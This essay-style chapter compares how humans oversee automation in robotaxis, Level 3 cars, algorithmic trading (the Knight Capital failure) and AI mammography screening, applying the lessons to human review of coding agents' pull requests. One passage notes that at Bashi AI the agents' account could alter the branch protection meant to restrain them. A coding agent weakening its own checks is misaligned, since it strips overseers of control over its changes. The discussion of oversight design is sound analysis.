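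The human role in an automated car depends more on who has to respond when the automation fails than on how much of the driving the car does. A Level 2 car might handle every turn of a journey and still need constant supervision, because the driver has to catch any failure. A Level 3 car needs someone in the driver's seat who is awake and ready to take over. A Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop, so it needs no driver as long as it stays within its limits.

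The levels don't measure ability, either. BMW's Level 3 system worked at up to 60 km/h on German motorways. A Level 2 system from the same company works at up to 130 km/h, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

### Why Level 3 was hard to sell

Unlike Level 2, Level 3 permits drivers to look away, so in a traffic jam they can read or watch a film. Mercedes introduced its version in 2022 and BMW followed in March 2024, but by early 2026 both had dropped it from their updated models (heise, *Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes had been the only company to offer such a system in private cars in the United States (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its own in 2025.

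BMW cited weak demand and limited benefit to customers when it dropped Level 3. Its Level 3 option cost €6,000, while the faster Level 2 option cost €1,450 on another model. S&P Global (2026) adds that Level 3 systems often switched themselves off, which disappointed buyers. A Level 2 system is also easier to sell abroad. BMW can offer its Level 2 replacement in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

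Handing control back to the driver is a deeper problem. International rules for these systems generally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. At 95 km/h, the top speed of the Mercedes system, a car covers about 264 meters in that time. The driver has to put down a book, work out what is happening and take control, much like a pilot returning from rest. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that carmakers had managed this problem but not solved it. Carmakers did this partly by restricting speeds and roads, which also made the product less useful.

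Responsibility probably also helps set the human role. In a Level 2 car, the driver remains fully responsible, so the manufacturer can automate more of the driving without promising that the driver may stop watching. But the driver then has to supervise a machine that is usually right, and can become complacent. Vendors of coding agents have a similar arrangement when their contracts make the customer responsible for checking the output.

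Level 3 may return, as General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Cheaper sensors and higher speeds could make Level 3 worth buying. So far, though, commercial success has come below Level 3, in cars whose drivers must keep watching the road, and above it, in robotaxis with no driver.

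### How robotaxi companies removed the driver

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, began with safety drivers, employees who sat behind the wheel and could take over. In 2020 it opened a service without them to the public near Phoenix. Its cars drive only in areas the company has mapped and tested, so it never had to show that they could drive everywhere. It expands these areas in steps, and in October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five regions within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

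Regulators can also grant permits in steps. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Officials get evidence from each stage before they decide on the next, and they can withdraw a permit. Some other states have looser rules.

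Waymo also publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares how often they crashed with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
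| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is far too large to be luck, though it reflects a choice by the company's researchers to adjust the human figures for the streets where its cars drive most. In the second row, they also adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the second row would still show about 74% fewer crashes for Waymo.

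Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. Its cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Empty cars can't explain the whole drop in injuries, because crashes that set off an airbag fell just as much.

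The data provide little evidence about deaths. At the national average of somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only three or four over this distance. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results don't apply to driving in general. Within those limits, the data are strong evidence that removing the driver made the roads safer. Federal rules require companies to report such crashes, and Waymo identifies the reports it used, so other researchers can check the count.

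### The people who advise the cars

If a fallen tree or a confusing set of cones blocks the road, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote agent, who suggests what to do. The car may reject the suggestion. SAE's driving standard classes this as remote assistance, which differs from remote driving, in which a distant person takes over the whole driving task (CleanTechnica, *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels*, 2021). Waymo told Congress that its staff had never driven its robotaxis remotely on US roads (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

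Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes this ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It adds that China long required about one agent for every three cars but has since relaxed the rule.

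The ratio does limit how much time people can spend helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, so agents spent less than two minutes per ride on average, even if they were never idle. But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. If each answer took ten seconds, the same staff could answer about one request per mile driven.

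Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests. Waymo and six other companies refused to give that number to US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the refusals are documented. The number will matter more as the fleet grows. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At the February ratio, it would need about 470 agents on duty at a time.

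Advice can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. Such a mistake doesn't appear in crash rates unless the car hits somebody.

### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 both won permission to charge for driverless rides there at any hour. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

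Pulling over was the car's fallback, and having a fallback is what lets a Level 4 car operate without a driver. Pulling over is usually the safest response, but here it made the injury worse. A remote adviser could have prevented this only if the car had stayed still and asked first. Software teams also rely on fallbacks, and an automatic revert could likewise make a problem worse if it restored old code that can't read records the new code has already written.

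Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself. Its staff showed officials the video but didn't tell them about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

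Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that its cars also received remote help, 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo's 70 agents could help at most 2.3% of its fleet at once if each advised one car at a time. Staffing figures alone therefore can't show that Waymo's cars need much less help than Cruise's did. The published crash record is better evidence for letting Waymo's cars drive.

### How software differs

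The table compares the two fields with the hypothetical billing service.

| | Airliner | Robotaxi | Billing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from failure to harm | Seconds to minutes | Often a second or less | Minutes to months |
| Safe way to stop | None until it reaches a runway | Usually stopping or pulling over | Switching off the feature or reverting |
| What nobody can undo | Deaths and injuries | Deaths and injuries | Leaked data, and some wrong records |
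| Comparable trials | Millions of flights with two pilots, none with one | Hundreds of millions of similar miles | Thousands of changes, each different |
| Who can refuse permission | Aviation regulators | State and federal agencies | Mostly the company itself |

The human role depends largely on whether a machine can stop safely and wait for help. A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually wait at the roadside for advice from someone thousands of miles away. An aircraft in flight can't wait, so someone capable has to be aboard. A pull request can wait for days without harm, unless it fixes something already broken, so human approval before a merge is far easier to arrange than a Level 3 handover.

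After release, software looks more like Level 3. If a billing service fails at three in the morning, an alarm wakes an engineer who may never have read the code. The research on pilots suggests that the engineer will think less clearly for up to half an hour after waking, and the service will keep charging customers in the meantime. Automatically turning off retries would limit the damage during that time.

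Trials are harder to compare. If no accident happens in N trials, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ N. If airliners have one fatal accident in five million flights, showing directly that flights with one pilot in cruise are no worse would take 15 million of them without a fatal accident. Regulators won't permit even the first such flight, so they have to rely on simulators and on tests of the equipment with two pilots aboard. Robotaxi companies could start with safety drivers in a small area, and minor crashes are common enough to measure within a few years.

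Software needs far fewer trials. If people let a serious fault through in 0.2% of changes, 1,500 unreviewed changes without a serious fault would show that dropping review is no worse. A company that merges 50 changes a day would reach that number in 30 working days. But safe changes to the invoice layout are weak evidence that changes to the payment code are safe, so the company would have to count each kind separately. It would also have to find the faults. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes, but most organizations in LeadDev's survey didn't track production defects, even though many software companies make enough changes to settle the question.

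Nobody needs a permit to let an agent merge code into a billing service, and no agency could have suspended StrongDM's software factory as California suspended Cruise. Software that flies an aircraft is an exception. Aviation regulators have to accept it, and the usual standard, DO-178C, requires independent verification of the most critical parts. For most other software, the person who can block a merge is an administrator who controls branch protection and works for the company that wants to ship the code.

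## How securities trading and medical imaging set the human role

A stockbroker's computers may send thousands of orders in a second, far too many for a person to approve each one. Breast cancer screening is slower, but it has too few radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Both fields have automated some of the work, under rules that set which parts people still do.

### From floor traders to algorithms

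People used to negotiate every trade on the floor of a stock exchange. A broker took a customer's order to the spot where dealers traded that stock and agreed on a price with them. The New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to its floor electronically in 1976, and during the 2000s computers took over most of the work of matching buyers and sellers.

Brokers also automated the decisions about how to trade. If a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares, a single order would push the price up, so an algorithm splits it into many small orders and chooses when and where to send each one. A person still decides to buy the shares, but the program makes the hundreds of choices that follow. Prices can move in a fraction of a second, so a broker that waited for human approval of each small order would get worse prices than its competitors.

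Several safeguards replaced approval, and people have a part in each of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each order | A program refuses orders that break a limit | The limits |
| Testing | The firm runs an algorithm away from the live market | Whether to release it |
| Monitoring | A program raises an alert when trading looks unusual | What caused it and whether to stop |
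| Kill switch | The firm cancels all its waiting orders at once | When to use it |
| Market halt | The exchange stops trading after a large price move | The size of the move, in advance |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access. The broker's system must block an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or seems to duplicate an earlier one. The broker must generally manage these controls itself, so a customer can't loosen the limits on its own orders. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

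The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, require a firm to test an algorithm before using it and then start it under preset limits on the number of products, orders and trading venues, in effect a staged release. The firm must also have a kill switch. Once an algorithm has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize every new algorithm and every substantial update.

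As a last safeguard, American exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. Exchanges also pause a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had added code for it to SMARS, the system that split up customers' orders and sent them to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened next.

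The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded, so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to its eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and no colleague checked the work. The staged release didn't expose the mistake because orders for the exchange's new program didn't arrive until 1 August.

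Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

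Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this made it worse. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Price-based halts would not have contained the problem either. The SEC reported price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks, so most of Knight's unwanted trading happened at fairly ordinary prices.

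An enforced limit on Knight's own positions would have worked much better. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. The monitoring program raised no alerts, fell behind in heavy trading, and showed positions without their limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

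Knight was losing $10 million a minute while its technicians looked for the cause. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second, and stopping there would have cost Knight about $140,000 at that rate. A workable limit might have been higher, because the account also held positions from other sources. Even a $100 million limit, though, would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million.

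### What the SEC found missing

The SEC faulted Knight for lacking automatic controls where orders left SMARS, such as a check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system from the market. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading, and it fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

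But the SEC also wanted another person involved. It found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have prevented the episode. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Trading has therefore not given up human approval of code. Traders stopped approving individual orders, but an order corresponds to a single charge by the billing service, which nobody suggests a person should approve. Releasing a new algorithm is the equivalent of a merge. EU law requires a person to authorize the release, and the SEC criticized Knight for having only one technician involved.

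The rules also identify who is accountable for the controls. FINRA oversees American brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* guidance describes regular testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register, which an engineer who writes a billing service does not have to do.

Certification did little at Knight. In March 2012, its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. A supporting report with statements from eight senior employees contained a similar error. The chief executive didn't notice it, and believed the certificate said what the rule required.

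### Hard limits for a billing service

The billing company could copy the check that securities trading uses before each order. A small program between the billing service and the payment processor could refuse a second subscription charge for the same customer and month, even if the two charges carried different keys. It would prevent the double charges even if the agent, the tests and the reviewer all missed the fault. It might occasionally block a legitimate charge, which a person would have to release.

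The agent must not be able to change such a program, just as a broker's customers can't change the broker's limits. But at Bashi AI, the agents' account could change the branch protection that was supposed to restrain them.

Limits of this kind work on things a program can count. A trading loss appears in dollars within seconds, but a customer who opens another customer's invoice breaks no limit on price or quantity. Wrong tax figures can also look plausible individually. Knight could at least sell its unwanted shares at a loss, but a company can't recall leaked data.

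Trading also has outsiders who can intervene. A broker can block a customer's orders, and an exchange can halt a stock, without waiting for the firm that caused the trouble to notice it. When software causes trouble, the company running it usually has to intervene itself. A payment processor might cut off a billing service that produced too many disputed charges, but only after customers complained.

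### Two readers for each mammogram

In breast cancer screening, many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they disagree or are unsure, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study known as PRAIM, describes the work as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Radiologists therefore have to stay alert for something that rarely appears, a problem similar to the one Bainbridge described.

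A second reader of a mammogram catches some cancers that the first misses, but doubles the reading work. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify the women who needed two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of examinations. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring examinations.

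Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start, but the AI's marks on the image stayed hidden until the radiologists switched them on at the end of their reading. They could therefore form their own view of the image before seeing which areas the AI had marked. They also still decided whether to recall the patient.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. It concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are the closest equivalent in screening to software faults that reach customers.

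| Result | Screening with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is far stronger evidence than software companies have for their review policies, because the women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

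The interval-cancer result is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out an increase of more than 18%. But a difference this small could easily be chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

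The rise in sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found later, when they might have been harder to treat, but some might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were invasive and that the least aggressive early type did not increase.

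The radiologists still had an important role in deciding which of the women flagged by the program to recall. The program flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling them all automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 the radiologists recalled.

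Other research suggests that AI could take a larger role in some settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. In that study, AI with one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. But a program that works at one site may not work at another. University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) reports a test of a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. With a single threshold for all three types, the AI-based screening did notably worse than two human readers. Using a separate threshold for each type helped, but results on one type remained poor.

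### Systems that decide without a doctor

Regulators have allowed a few systems to settle cases with no doctor looking at the image. Each has a narrow task.

| System | First authorized | What it decides alone | What still goes to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | United States, 2018 | Whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | Patients with signs of disease |
| ChestLink | EU, 2022 | That a chest X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray |
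| Vara | EU, 2026 | That a screening mammogram is clearly normal | Every other mammogram |

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Under targets set in advance, it had to detect at least 85% of people with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

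IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, but it can be used at an ordinary appointment, so it can reach the many people with diabetes who skip their yearly eye examination. Like Garmin's emergency landing system, it is often used where no expert would otherwise be involved.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, searches a chest X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality and writes a report only if it finds none, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. Before a clinic uses the system, Oxipit runs it on that clinic's X-rays. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says ChestLink reports on its own only when its confidence is high. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a review by the consultancy Hardian Health, accepts that this is a significant breakthrough but would call it partial autonomy.

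In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained EU certification for what it calls autonomous triage of mammograms. Vara (2026) limits this to organized screening programs, so it doesn't cover women who see a doctor about a symptom. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the possible saving is large. No program has to use the system, and some national guidelines forbid it.

Certification may make the published evidence for this use seem stronger than it is. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara relies on PRAIM, a study in which AI supported radiologists instead of replacing them. The 119 radiologists chose when to use AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Vara paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive. The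 certifying body may have seen other evidence, but screening programs can't judge the new use from PRAIM alone.

Vara monitors its AI by tracking changes in X-ray machines, daily performance, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If these move outside set limits, the monitoring system returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara compares this to an autopilot handing control back to pilots. The handover is easier than in an aircraft, because a mammogram can wait for days. It still requires enough radiologists to take the work back, which a screening program wouldn't have if it had cut staff to match the lighter load.

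Some failures would also take a long time to show up in the cancer detection rate. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 12 cancers. If the AI starts mistakenly clearing one cancer in ten, the site will find about 11 a month. Chance moves the monthly count by three or four, so the shortfall would take nearly three years to stand out. The daily signals could reveal a broken or altered machine much sooner, but perhaps not a kind of cancer the AI tends to overlook.

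### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

When a radiologist reads an image with AI's help, the radiologist normally remains responsible for the diagnosis. When an autonomous system makes the diagnosis without a radiologist, the American Medical Association's 2019 policy is that the developer should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. The maker of IDx-DR, one such system, has said that it does so. This is only one company's commitment, but it contrasts with coding-agent contracts that make the customer responsible for checking the output.

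There is little settled law beyond that. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers injury, so it could apply to a missed cancer. The patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the delay caused harm. One missed cancer might not be enough to prove a defect, since no screening method finds them all. National law would determine whether the hospital or screening program was at fault for using the system.

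In the United States, payment rules protect the radiologist's role more directly than liability does. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that dropped the physician would lose income on those patients. The payers could change this rule, and Medicare already pays for autonomous diabetic eye examinations.

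American regulators also seem likely to see more systems that leave the doctor less to write. In June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). The status speeds up the agency's assessment but does not authorize sales. A radiologist who approves drafts all day will face much the same risk of complacency as an engineer who approves an agent's pull requests.

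### Why demand for radiologists rose

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton has since said the remark was only about analyzing images. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them.

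These figures don't show that AI reads images badly. Patients are older, more Americans have health insurance, and AI has made some scans faster and cheaper, which encourages doctors to order more. Besides reading images, radiologists advise colleagues and carry out procedures. Because demand is rising and training places are limited, pay would probably have gone up even if AI had saved each radiologist some time.

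In practice, AI often does not reduce radiologists' workload. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in 2026, found AI in 75% of British radiology departments, but only one department in five said that it had reduced the workload. The college campaigns for more radiologists, so it has an interest in the findings, but every department answered its survey. It estimates that Britain has 32% fewer senior radiologists than it needs, up from 29% a year earlier.

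The MASAI trial in Sweden reduced readings by 44% because its rules removed the second reader from most cases. By contrast, a program that only marks an image leaves the radiologist with the same image to read, plus the marks to check. AI comments on a pull request have the same limitation if a person must still review the whole change.

Software companies can remove the human reviewer much more easily than hospitals can. In Britain, the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year over five years while the staff who read them grew by 3.9% a year, so each radiologist's load rose by about 10% in total. Hospitals generally can't respond to a backlog by leaving scans unread, so more scans mean more work for radiologists. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, each reviewer's load doubled and many changes skipped human review. A software company can produce more code without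 giving reviewers more work if it lets enough changes skip review.

### Sorting code as screening sorts mammograms

The Claude Code team's classifier, which sends each change to zero, one or two people, closely resembles these screening systems. MASAI used one or two readers, and Vara's certificate also allows none.

Medical regulators have let classifiers remove reviewers, whereas Mawer's rule for code only lets a classifier add them. ChestLink and Vara remove the doctor from the cases that look safest, because those make up most of the work. Mawer's rule is safer for a company that doesn't know how often its classifier is wrong. A company that had measured its classifier's error rate as carefully as MASAI did would have better grounds for relaxing the rule.

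A software company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning low-risk changes to one reviewer or none, but it would need a lot of changes. MASAI's sample-size calculation called for 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in a harm that affects about two in 1,000. If serious faults reach customers in 0.2% of changes, a company would need roughly as many changes, which would take eight years at 50 a working day. At Anthropic's September rate of more than 30,000 merges a day, it would take less than four days. The 1,500 faultless changes in the earlier example would give an answer sooner, but only if unreviewed changes had a fault rate well below 0.2%. At 0.2%, about three of the 1,500 would contain a serious fault.

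The trial would also need a reliable way to find the faults. In Swedish breast screening, doctors examine tissue from suspected cancers, and a registry records cancers that screening missed. Radiologists also look for signs of cancer in every mammogram, whereas code reviewers have to check for different things in different pull requests.

At a software company, the same model may write a change, judge its risk and review it, whereas a screening program's AI does not create the images it reads.

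A single mistake can also harm many more people in coding than in medical imaging. A mammogram that the AI wrongly clears harms one woman, so the average miss rate gives a fair idea of the total damage. But one code change that a classifier wrongly exempts from human review can charge every customer twice.
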